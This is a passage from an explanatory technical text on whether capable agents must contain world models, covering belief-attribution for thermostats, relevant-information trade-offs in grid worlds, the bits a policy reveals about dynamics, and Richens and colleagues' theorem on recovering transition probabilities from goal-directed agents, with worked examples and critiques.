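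1. List the combinations of switch position and temperature that occur in this cycle: on at 19 or 20 °C, and off at 20 or 21 °C. Once the system is in one of these combinations, it never leaves the list, and all of them satisfy a goal of staying between 19 and 21 °C.
2. Interpret each switch position as a belief that the temperature is one of those paired with it. "On" then means "19 or 20", and "off" means "20 or 21".
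3. Check that the beliefs change sensibly. If the heater is on, a careful reasoner who starts from "19 or 20" would expect 20 or 21 °C at the next step. If the reading is 21, the switch moves to "off", which allows for 21. If it is 20, the switch stays at "on", which allows for 20.
4. Check that the beliefs fit the goal. Every temperature they allow is acceptable, so by its own attributed beliefs the thermostat is succeeding.

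The same argument works for any agent, because a list of combinations that the system never leaves always gives beliefs that update consistently. These beliefs may be vaguer than the evidence warrants. For example, the thermostat has just read exactly 20 °C, but its switch position means only "19 or 20". Virgo and his co-authors allow this kind of forgetting.

The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. Suppose the acceptable range is 18 to 22 °C. An observer can keep the list above or use a longer one that includes every starting point from which this thermostat stays in range. On the longer list, "on" means "between 18 and 21" and "off" means "between 19 and 22". Nothing in the thermostat makes either interpretation correct. The observer also chooses what counts as part of the agent and what its goal is.

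Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's vehicles somewhere between two extremes, a doorstop and a detective. The doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it is always the same, roughly that the door is in one of the positions it can occupy while the doorstop is there. The detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues would like a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation but do not attempt one.

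The theorem covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and extending it to random ones is not obvious, according to the paper that presents it. It also requires that the agent never fail. *E. coli* tumbles at random and makes progress only on average, so the theorem does not directly apply to its climbing. A related paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), connects models in Francis and Wonham's sense with beliefs of this kind, but it assumes that the controller can fully observe the system it controls.

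### Whether the dispute is settled

The theorem shows that "every good regulator has a model" and "some good regulators have no model" can both be true, because "model" means something different in each claim. Brooks denied that his robots needed to build, store and consult a description of the world, and Virgo and his co-authors do not claim otherwise. They also do not conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that a designer should begin by building a model.

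This seems to change the meaning of "model" more than it resolves the original dispute. The theorem states an equivalence, so an engineer who learns that a thermostat admits such beliefs learns only that it regulates. The new meaning is still useful for describing how much an agent's internal state depends on its surroundings. For example, the doorstop has one possible belief, the thermostat has two, and the detective has a great many.

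The internal model principle is closer to the original dispute because it concerns the controller's own dynamics, which an engineer could look for. But it applies under narrower conditions, and a controller can satisfy it with a single stored number. Neither result implies that an agent can predict the effects of actions it has not taken.

The difference matters when the environment changes. If someone replaced the thermostat's heater with a cooler, as in the first section, the model the observer attributes to the thermostat would be wrong, and no position of the switch could represent the change.

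## Maximising a single reward

A thermostat has to read the room's temperature repeatedly, but its designer needed to learn only once that the heater warms the room. Researchers have calculated how many bits of each kind of information are involved when an agent maximises a reward, and the two amounts can differ greatly for the same agent. If a house is so cold that the heating should always be on, the best policy uses no information about the current temperature, but learning that this policy is best still provides information about the house.

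### Information about the present state

*Relevant information*, a concept due to Polani and colleagues, is the least information about the present state that an agent must use per decision to reach a given level of reward. As van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, define it, it is a minimum over policies:

relevant information = min I(S;A), over all policies that reach the required reward,

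where S is the present state and A is the action. The minimum depends on the task and the environment, not on how anyone builds the agent. If an agent's sensors or internal connections carry less than this, no policy will bring it up to the required reward. Van Dijk and Polani expect organisms to keep their intake low because information costs energy. For example, van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, puts the eye's share of a resting fly's energy consumption at 10%.

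A three-by-three grid is small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts on any square except the goal and moves north, south, east or west. Each step reduces the reward by one unit, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The calculation gives equal weight to the eight starting squares.

Suppose the goal is the north-west corner. In the rest of the top row the agent must go west, and in the rest of the left column it must go north. In the other four squares, both moves lie on a shortest route. An agent that always goes west in those four squares uses 0.81 bits per decision. If it tosses a coin there instead, its routes are just as short, but it uses only 0.5 bits:

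I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The coin reduces the information the agent must process because the agent then behaves in those four squares exactly as it does on average. It needs to know its position only when it is next to a wall and one of the two moves would be wasted.

A goal in the centre requires 1.5 bits on average. The agent needs 2 bits in each of the four squares beside the centre, because each requires a different move, and 1 bit in each corner, because a corner rules out two of the four moves.

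| Goal | Information per decision (bits) | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0 | 3.69 |
| Corner | 0.25 | 2.43 |
| Corner | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Centre | 0 | 9 |
| Centre | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With no information, the agent heading for the corner chooses north or west with equal probability everywhere, while the one heading for the centre moves at random. In the row for 0.25 bits, an agent beside a wall walks into it one time in nine. The first quarter of a bit shortens the route by 1.26 steps on average and the second by only 0.18, so an agent that can tolerate slightly longer routes needs much less information.

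A trade-off curve plots the best achievable reward against the amount of information the agent may use. The curve never slopes downwards, because an agent that may use more information can still follow any policy that uses less. Van Dijk calculated that, in a larger rectangular grid, the best policy needs 0.35 bits per decision for a goal in the corner and 1.19 bits for one in the centre.

The policies on the curve have a common form:

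π(a|s) = p(a) × exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall, and U(s,a) is the total reward it can expect afterwards. The number β sets how much reward matters compared with information, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. When β is close to zero, the agent does nearly the same thing in every state. As β grows, the agent gradually stops taking inferior actions and divides its choices among equally good ones in proportion to p(a), which produces the coin toss in the nine-square grid.

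Both p(a) and U(s,a) depend on the policy, so a program has to start from a guess and recalculate all three until they stop changing. Van Dijk reports that this usually works well but that nobody has proved it always will.

### Choosing where to need information

The calculation for the grid counts every square equally, but an agent's moves determine where it spends its time. The agent may therefore be able to avoid places where decisions require a lot of information.

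Van Dijk and Polani tested this in a simulated world that an agent crosses from west to east by jumping. It can stay dry by taking a northern land route or either of two lines of lily pads, and all three routes are equally good. On the lily pads, half of all jumps land one square too far north or south, so each point has only one best move. On land, several moves are usually equally good.

An agent that minimised information one decision at a time was as likely to take the northern lily pads as the land route beside them. An agent that also counted the information it would need later took the land route whenever possible. It earned the same reward as the first agent with 25% less information, 0.78 bits per decision, although it needed extra information in the first few jumps to reach the easier route. The advantage shrank when the agents could settle for a lower reward. Van Dijk and Polani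 note that estimating future needs also requires processing, which their figures do not include.

The measured amount of information also depends on how the squares are weighted. For one of the best policies in this world, counting all squares equally gave 0.86 bits, but the agent used 1.07 bits per decision when squares were weighted by how often the agent visited them.

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, measure a broader quantity, which they call information-to-go. It counts the information in both the agent's choices and the environment's responses, over the whole future. They show that it can be calculated one step at a time, as reinforcement learning calculates future reward. In their maze, an agent with a very small information allowance moves almost at random and eventually reaches the goal by chance, while an agent with a larger allowance takes shorter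 routes. Their totals are not comparable with the bits per decision above, because a long journey through an unpredictable environment can have a high information-to-go even if each choice is simple.

### Information about the goal

An agent that may receive different goals must also use information about which one it has. Van Dijk measures this as I(G;A|S), the number of bits by which knowing the goal G reduces uncertainty about the action A when the state S is already known.

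In his main example, doorways connect several rooms, and any square may be the destination. Identifying the destination takes 9.4 bits, but the best policy needs only 1.06 bits of goal information per decision. With four possible moves, it could never use more than 2 bits. The agent still has to store the full 9.4 bits somewhere, because it needs different parts of them at different times. For instance, until it leaves a room, it only needs to know which door to use.

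Goal information and state information can partly replace each other. Van Dijk gives the example of taking the stairs, where neither the present floor nor the destination alone is enough to decide between up and down. If someone on a random floor of an eight-floor building wants to reach another random floor, choosing correctly every time takes 0.61 bits about the goal and 0.61 bits about the present floor. A person who knows their present floor exactly, but only whether the destination is in the upper or lower half, can still choose correctly 93% of the time. Their choices depend less on the goal (0.49 bits) and more on the present floor (0.73 bits). If they instead know the destination exactly but only which half they are in, the two figures swap and the success rate is still 93%.

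In his simulations, van Dijk found that this exchange is possible only when performance is less than optimal. In the staircase example, this is because someone who never makes a mistake has exactly one correct choice for each pair of floors, which fixes both quantities.

Limiting goal information also makes behaviour more routine. The agent has to act the same way for different goals wherever it can to use as little of that information as possible. Van Dijk's agent therefore favoured lines through each room that were level with the doorways, even though other routes were just as short. An agent that chose evenly among the shortest routes showed no such preference.

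Sub-goals appeared in the same simulations, although van Dijk had not specified any. He calculated how much new goal information the agent needed at each square and how much old information it could discard. Both amounts were high around doorways. Once the agent entered a room, it no longer needed to know which door led there, but it did need to know where in the room its destination was. The agent also needed new information where the paths between different doorways crossed, but it could discard little there.

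In a further test, van Dijk allowed the agent only a few categories for describing its goal. With four, six or nine rooms of equal size, the agent used the categories' capacity most fully when there was one category per room. When one of six rooms was much larger than the rest, seven categories worked best, with the extra one dividing the large room. These results are encouraging, but they come from small grids with obvious rooms, so they are weaker evidence that limits on information would produce useful sub-goals in an environment without such clear divisions.

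### Information about the environment's dynamics

None of these quantities measures what a policy reveals about the effects of actions. Harwood and colleagues asked how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment's dynamics would learn from being told which policy is best there. For an environment with n states and m actions, their answer is

I(X;Π) = n log₂ m bits,

where X is the environment's full set of transition probabilities and Π is the optimal policy.

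The room from the first section, which has three states and two actions, illustrates the proof. Suppose the observer knows that only the comfortable state earns a reward but considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely, so that for all it knows, switching the heater on might cool the room. The proof sorts the possible rooms into eight groups by which of the eight possible policies is best.

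Some environments have more than one best policy, but they make up a negligible share of all environments, in the way that a line has no area. The difference in reward between two policies is a *real analytic* function of the transition probabilities, a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because the two policies earn different rewards in at least one environment. Suppose that, in a state where the policies choose different actions, one of those actions leads straight to the most rewarding state, and every other action in the environment leads to a random state.

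The eight groups must also be the same size. In any room where the best policy is to heat only when the room is cold, swapping the effects of "on" and "off" in the cold state makes never heating the best policy. This is because never heating now has exactly the effect that heating only when cold had before, and every other policy also has a counterpart that earns what that policy earned before the swap. The swap only exchanges some of the numbers that describe the room, so it doesn't change the volume of a group of rooms, and repeating it restores the original room. The two groups are therefore the same size.

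The same argument works for any two policies, so learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities to an eighth of their original volume. This provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ equal groups, so learning the best policy provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The agent may add up its rewards over a fixed period, give later rewards less weight, or maximise its long-run average. If it counts only a single step, every state must be a possible starting point. The result does not cover rewards that also depend on the action. For example, if fuel costs money, swapping the effects of "on" and "off" would not swap their costs, so the groups could differ in size. The result also excludes goals that require an exact sequence of states and actions.

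For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits about the dynamics. The dynamics consist of 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent real numbers, because for each state and action, 19 probabilities determine the twentieth. Recording one binary digit of each would take 1,900 bits. The policy therefore leaves almost all of the dynamics undetermined. In the three-state room, the observer might learn that heating is best when the room is cold, but not whether the room takes ten minutes or an hour to warm up.

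The 46 bits are also the length of the policy written as a table of 20 entries, at about 2.3 bits each. This length does not depend on how much state information the agent uses. If the same action is best in all 20 states, the agent uses zero bits about the state at every decision, but its policy still carries 46 bits about the dynamics. Conversely, a policy table filled in at random might use up to 2.3 bits about the state at every decision while carrying no information about the environment.

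### What the theorem assumes

The result depends heavily on the prior. Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem from the uniform prior to any prior that is unchanged by relabelling the actions. They also show that a policy of this kind can reveal at most n log₂ m bits under any prior, and that the policy reveals this much only if every policy is equally likely to be the best. Someone who knows what heaters do has a very different prior. If they are 90% sure that heating is best in the cold state, finding out whether it is provides only 0.47 bits instead of 1.

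"Almost every environment" can also exclude the ones people care about. The nine-square grid is one of the exceptions with no volume, because four of its squares have two equally good moves. More generally, a uniform prior gives zero probability to environments in which some transitions are impossible, such as jumping from one corner of a grid to the other, and most ordinary environments have such restrictions. So n log₂ m is a good measure of what a policy reveals to an observer who knows nothing about the environment, but a poor estimate for one who knows what sort of environment it is.

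The observer must also know what the reward is and that the policy is exactly optimal. A slightly worse policy could carry less information. If each of the 20 entries had a 10% chance of being wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other four actions, about 33 of the 46 bits would remain. This does not show how many bits an agent needs to achieve, say, 99% of the best possible reward, because an error may be disastrous or may affect only a state that the agent hardly ever visits. Harwood and colleagues do not answer that question.

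They also assume that the agent sees the exact state, has no memory and never chooses at random. With partial observability, a table with one entry per state would not be enough. The theorem does not establish where in an agent the information is, or in what form. For example, a designer may have worked out the whole table in advance.

### What an agent has to learn

If nobody supplies the information in advance, the agent has to learn it from experience. A learner that starts with as little knowledge as the observer in the theorem needs at least 46 bits to find the best policy for 20 states and 5 actions. Watching where an action leads provides at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so it must observe at least 11 transitions. In practice it would need far more, because it would have to try most of the 100 combinations of state and action many times to estimate the probabilities of their outcomes. When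 two policies are almost equally good, finding out which is better could take an enormous number of trials and make hardly any difference to the reward.

A less ambitious target needs fewer bits. Suppose a controller can choose among 1,000 heating schedules whose merits are unrelated, and it starts with no knowledge of them. Identifying the best schedule takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Choosing any of the best hundred takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and choosing any from the better half takes 1 bit. The number of trials falls even faster. To be sure of finding the best schedule, the controller may have to try nearly all of them, but random trials find one of the best hundred after about ten attempts on average.

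Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*. They separate the environment from the *learning target*, which is what the agent is trying to find out, and relate the reward lost during learning to the number of bits the target requires. Their analysis also depends on how much reward the agent gives up to gain each bit, since an agent can lose a lot of reward learning a target with few bits if the only informative actions earn little reward.

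In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy let the agent calculate the target instead of having someone choose it. The designer sets a single number, the amount of reward worth giving up to save a bit, and the agent looks for the target that best balances reward against bits. This is *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. The mathematics closely resembles that of relevant information, except that the bits describe the unknown environment instead of the present state.

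Using less information about the state can also reduce what an agent has to learn. If the agent with 20 states treats them as five groups and takes the same action throughout each group, its policy has only five entries, or about 12 bits. It earns less reward wherever the best action differs between states in the same group. The agent or its designer also needs some knowledge of the environment to choose the groups well, just as the controller needs some idea of what a good schedule can achieve to recognise one.

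## Achieving many different goals

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy for a single reward carries only about 46 bits about the effects of actions. A policy that does well at many goals can carry far more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible at a large enough set of multi-step goals, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent or watching the environment.

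One of their examples suggests why. A maintenance robot has to repair a machine or, failing that, find an engineer. If an observer knows that the robot chooses well and sees it set off to find the engineer, the observer can infer that finding the engineer is at least about as likely to succeed as the repair. Each choice gives one comparison between two probabilities, and with enough comparisons of the right kind, the observer can work out the probabilities.

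### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem applies to a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent always sees the exact state. The environment must also be *communicating*, which means that for any two states, some sequence of actions has a chance of leading from the first to the second. A room that can always be warmed or cooled again meets this condition, but a room containing a vase that can break does not, because a broken vase can't become whole again.

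Goals consist of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and several sequences can form an either-or goal, which the agent achieves by completing any one of them. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and then the living room, or the living room and then the kitchen, before returning to its charger. The *goal depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, which is three for this robot.

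The agent never chooses at random, though its choices may depend on the whole history so far. Its *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best achievable performance. For every goal of depth n or less,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest achievable probability.

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. If the best possible agent would succeed only 1% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 0.9% of the time. The failure rate is a relative form of regret, unlike the difference in percentage points used earlier for the heating controller.

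Write P for the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ for the observer's estimate of it. The theorem is that an observer who can put goals to the agent can always obtain an estimate with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimates for all the transitions together make up a world model in the strict sense used since the first section.

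### How an observer extracts a probability

Suppose that one step of heating makes a cold room comfortable with probability 0.3. An observer who does not know this number can find it by giving the heating controller the following goal. The controller must do one of two things:

- switch the heater on now, and then, over ten attempts at heating the cold room, have the room become comfortable at the next step *at most k times*; or
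- leave the heater off now, and then have this happen *more than k times* in ten attempts.

The first action commits the controller to one option by ruling out the other. After that, the controller has very little influence over the result. It must repeatedly get the room cold and then heat it for one step. Because the environment is communicating, the controller can always get back to a cold room eventually, and the goal sets no deadline. The result depends only on the number of successes, which follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time.

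| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than k |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

An optimal controller therefore makes a different choice at k = 3 than at k = 2. If heating had worked 70% of the time, the choice would have changed between k = 6 and k = 7.

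1. Pick a state, an action and a possible next state, along with some other action to mark the alternative.
2. Choose a number of attempts, N. The goal depth is then 2N + 1, because the opening action is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for the result.
3. Give the agent the either-or goal with increasing values of k, and record only its opening action each time.
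4. Call the smallest k for which it chooses "at most k" k*. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/N.
5. Repeat for every other combination of state, action and next state.

In the example, k* is 3 and the estimate is 0.25. The proof of the error bound uses k*/N instead, which gives 0.3. This estimate is better here because an optimal controller switches between 2 and 3 only if the true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36.

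The observer can start with the middle value of k and halve the range after each answer, which takes about five questions when N is 25, rather than one for every k. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so about 10,000 questions would cover all of them. Each answer supplies at most one bit, but the total isn't limited to 46 bits, because the agent has to respond to a different goal each time.

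### Agents that make mistakes

An agent doesn't have to be optimal to reveal the probability. If the controller wrongly chose "at most 2", it would succeed 38% of the time when 62% was possible, a failure rate of 0.38. Any controller with a failure rate of 0.37 or less must therefore change its choice at the same point as an optimal one. If the failure rate can be as high as 0.5, k* could be 2, 3 or 4.

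The general proof uses the same reasoning. The option the agent chooses must be at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the other. Let X be the number of successes in N attempts. Since the agent chose "more than" at k* − 1 and "at most" at k*, both P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This bound is one half for a perfect agent (δ = 0), which makes k* the median, and one third when δ is 0.5.

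So k* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality says that the chance of a result t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below it. It follows that k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean, NP. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N gives

|k*/N − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

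### How accurate the model has to be

When a probability is 0.5, an agent that never fails at goals of depth 51 must reveal it to within 0.1. The table gives the largest possible error for an agent that never fails, at other depths and probabilities.

| Goal depth | Attempts | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

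These limits equal one standard deviation of the estimate that someone would get by trying the action 25, 100 or 2,500 times and counting the outcomes. To match the top row this way, an agent would have to try each action 25 times in each state, or 2,500 trials in total in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. An agent that has to learn a policy for many goals from experience therefore faces a much larger task than one with a single reward, for which the information-theoretic minimum was 11 observed transitions.

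The bound is loose for nearly perfect agents. With 25 attempts, the point at which an optimal agent changes its choice narrows the probability to a range about 0.04 wide. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n, so for a perfect agent (δ = 0) it falls as 1/n.

They also stress that agents with high failure rates must have accurate models if their goals are long enough. A failure rate of 0.9 makes the bound about 3.2 times as large, and raising the depth from 51 to 501 brings the bound back to 0.1. This is correct, but it assumes that the failure rate stays at 0.9 as goals get longer. If the agent instead fell a further 1% short of the best with every sub-goal, its failure rate would be about 0.4 at depth 51 and 0.99 at depth 501. For a probability of 0.5, the bound would then be lowest at a depth of about 100, where it is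 0.12, and would rise for longer goals.

Rare transitions can be missing from the recovered model altogether. At a probability of 0.01 and a goal depth of 51, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability itself. With 25 attempts, an optimal agent bets on no successes whenever the probability is below about 2.7%, so it makes the same choices whether a transition happens 1% of the time or never. Telling those two cases apart takes at least 69 attempts, or a goal depth of 139. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of an environment, and under the theorem even a very capable agent may fail to capture rare transitions. That omission may be important, for example if a boiler controller's model leaves out a 1% chance that the boiler fails each time it starts.

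### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful result for goals of depth 1. To find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or a fact about such agents, Richens and colleagues examined *myopic* agents, which are optimal for goals that the next state must satisfy. They proved that a myopic agent's policy cannot be used to narrow down any individual transition probability.

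Suppose a controller always switches the heater on when asked to make a cold room comfortable at the next step. An observer who knows that the controller is optimal can infer that switching the heater on works at least as well as leaving it off. But if the heater is disconnected, both actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, and the chance that the room becomes comfortable could be anything from 0 to 1. The proof generalises this example. Any policy of a myopic agent is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever those effects are.

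A myopic policy can still carry information, since Harwood and colleagues' result also covers agents that look only one step ahead. Such a policy contains a ranking of actions, which makes some transition probabilities more likely than others without ruling any out.

The requirement for a model grows gradually with depth. A goal with a single attempt has depth 3, and the agent's choice shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. With three attempts, the depth is 7, and the agent's choices show which of four ranges the probability falls in, with boundaries at about 0.21, 0.5 and 0.79.

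### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm that uses unbroken runs as goals. For the room in which heating works 30% of the time, the observer first asks the controller to choose between one success and one failure, and it chooses failure. The observer then offers ten failures in a row or k successes in a row, for increasing k. The probability is 2.8% for ten failures, 9% for two successes and 2.7% for three successes, so an optimal controller switches to the ten failures at k = 3. Using 2.5, the midpoint between 2 and 3, and solving P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10 gives an estimate of 0.28. Each option is now a single sequence of results, whereas "at most 3 successes in ten attempts" covers 176 different sequences.

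The test environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from records of random actions, 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. The algorithm had access only to the agents' policies. The table gives the average error in the transition probabilities it recovered.

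| Steps of training | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Better-trained agents could also manage longer goals. For each agent, Richens and colleagues found the greatest goal depth at which the average failure rate was still 4%. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, which matches the form of the theorem's bound.

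Asking about goals deeper than 50 hardly improved the estimates. Most of the remaining error probably comes from what the agents had failed to learn. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.2, an estimate from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

Every agent failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A modest error in an agent's beliefs can cause such a failure. Suppose an agent believes that a transition has a probability of 0.55 when it is really 0.45, and must choose between a hundred successes in a row and a hundred failures. It will choose the successes, which are about half a billion times less likely. The observer can still learn a good deal from the other questions, because the point at which the agent changes its choice is only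 slightly off.

The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works when agents violate the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't provide evidence that agents develop world models, because these agents had them from the start, estimating transition probabilities from their training records and planning with the estimates. Testing agents trained without an explicit model would have been more informative about the theorem's main claim.

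The long runs would also be impractical for testing competence in the real world. If heating works 30% of the time, even the best controller would get fifty failures in a row only about twice in a hundred million tries. Richens and colleagues could calculate the failure rates because they knew the true probabilities. The original algorithm is better in this respect because one of its two options always has at least a 50% chance of success.

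### Whether the agent uses the model

The theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues state that it does not prove that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. The title of the latest version, in which general agents "contain" world models, fits this result better than the conference title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). A conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues has the slogan "Agents = World models", which the theorem does not support. An agent may contain much more than a world model, and an agent that pursues a single goal may contain very little of one.

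An agent can pass the observer's test with a lookup table, without planning or simulation. The room with three states and two actions has 12 independent transition probabilities. A controller could store a value of k* for each, look up the relevant one when given a goal, and choose "at most k" if k was at least k*. But each stored value is a transition probability, expressed as the expected number of successes in ten attempts. Any agent that answers all these questions correctly must have stored something equivalent or be able to calculate it.

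This result is much stronger than the earlier theorems about regulators because the recovered numbers have to agree with the environment's true probabilities, within a stated error. Conant and Ashby's definition allowed a constant action to count as a model, and the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute to a thermostat depend on the observer's choices.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can also underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent that has learned an excellent model may still make the wrong choices if it plans badly. An observer who can't assume that the agent is competent may still assume that it acts consistently on its own beliefs, and can then use the same questions to discover those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

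Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. The theorem does imply that even a model-free training method must put the information into the policy if the agent is to succeed at these goals. They add that this favours designs with an explicit model, since learning one is unavoidable, but that is less certain. Learning an implicit model along with everything else might be easier for a network than learning a separate one first, and the theorem does not compare the two. The theorem also does not apply to Brooks's robots, since nobody could give Allen a new sequence of sub-goals and expect it to carry them out.

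### Whether the goals are reasonable

The theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to depth n. With only two possible sub-goals for each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten sub-goals, and the number of ways to combine those sequences into either-or goals has 309 digits. No agent could be tested on more than a tiny fraction of these goals.

Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only a small subset of the goals, about n either-or goals for each transition probability. With 25 attempts, recovering all 1,900 independent probabilities in the experiment's environment would take about 47,500 goals. This is still a negligible share of the total, so their reply is a good one as far as the number of goals is concerned. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement in another way, by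 showing that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough and that the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. The paper also extends the result to random policies and hidden states.

Harwood and colleagues have a different objection. They find the goals unnatural and observe that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Nobody is likely to ask a heating controller to warm a room on at most three attempts out of ten. That goal is effectively a question about whether the probability that an attempt succeeds is above or below roughly 0.3. An agent that answers many such questions correctly clearly knows the probability. The harder part of the proof is showing how much it must know when some of its answers are wrong.

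The goals used in the proof also require hardly any skill in acting. The agent has to return to the same state repeatedly, but it can take as long as it likes, and it will often get there if it just keeps trying. A robot that needed a week to cross a room could pass all of these tests if it knew how often its attempts succeeded. Conversely, a robot could be quick and dexterous without knowing whether its grip fails on 5% or 10% of attempts.

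An observer may learn much less from more natural goals. Suppose people ask the controller only to make the room cold, comfortable or hot eventually, in any order they like. It can do this perfectly by heating the room when it is too cold for the current sub-goal and leaving the heater off when it is too hot. The same rule works whether heating succeeds 30% or 60% of the time, so an observer could give the controller thousands of such goals, of any depth, without learning which it was. Giving an agent many deep goals is therefore not enough to reveal the unknown probability. Some of the goals must require the agent to choose between options whose chances of success depend on that probability.

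Ordinary life does include such choices, including the maintenance robot's. They play the same role as the later decisions in Wentworth's theorem, which determine what a controller has to remember. The artificial goals set thresholds about 1/N apart for every transition. A robot with a varied job might face a few dozen thresholds for the transitions that matter to its work and none for the rest, so it would need a model that is precise in some places and almost empty in others. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably be sufficient for their result, and they leave finding simple ones to future work.

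## Hidden states and changed environments

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses well among enough long goals reveals its environment's transition probabilities, but their proof assumes that the agent always sees the exact state and that the environment never changes. Few real agents meet these conditions. A heating controller, for example, can't see whether a window is open in the next room, and someone may replace the boiler. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to know about hidden parts of its environment to be equally flexible.

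### Why hidden states break the proof

The proof relies on the agent's choice between two options, such as "at most three" or "more than three" successes in ten attempts at heating a cold room. A single transition probability determines which option is better if the agent sees the full state, but when part of the state is hidden, the better option depends on an average over the hidden possibilities.

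Suppose a window is equally likely to be open or shut at each attempt, and the controller sees only the temperature. Heating works 80% of the time if the window is shut and 20% if it is open, so overall it works half the time. In another room, where the figures are 60% and 40%, heating also works half the time. Any given sequence of temperature readings is equally likely in both rooms, so the same policies are best in both for any goal that concerns only the temperature. An observer could not tell which room the controller was in from its policies for such goals.

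The problem is worst if every state produces the same observation. Suppose the thermometer is broken and always reads 20 °C. If a goal concerns only the reading, either every policy achieves it or none does. Every policy is then optimal, so an optimal policy may be unrelated to the true transition probabilities.

### Three responses

Three papers from 2026 derive some kind of model despite hidden states, under considerably different assumptions. They are the paper by Cifuentes mentioned in the previous section; Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know*; and Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. A POMDP is a decision problem with hidden states.

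| | What the goals concern | How competent the agent must be | What the agent must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifuentes | True states, even if the agent can't see them | Failure rate below one half on every goal up to a given depth | Approximate transition probabilities of the true states |
| Goyal and Yadav | A sufficiently rich class of goals, in an environment that restarts | Optimal | A predictive model of its observations |
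| Nayebi | Bets on future observations | Low regret on average | Enough predictive information to choose the right side of most clear-cut bets |

Cifuentes avoids the problem of the broken thermometer by stating goals using the room's true temperature. The controller still has to choose between "at most three" and "more than three" successes, and it can't choose well without knowing roughly how often heating works. After that, it can switch the heater on and off at random, since the goals set no deadline, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so.

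Acting at random can help an agent that can't see the state. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look identical, but the agent must take one action in the first and a different action in the second to reach its goal. An agent without memory that always responds to the same observation with the same action will never reach the goal from the first state, but one that chooses at random eventually will.

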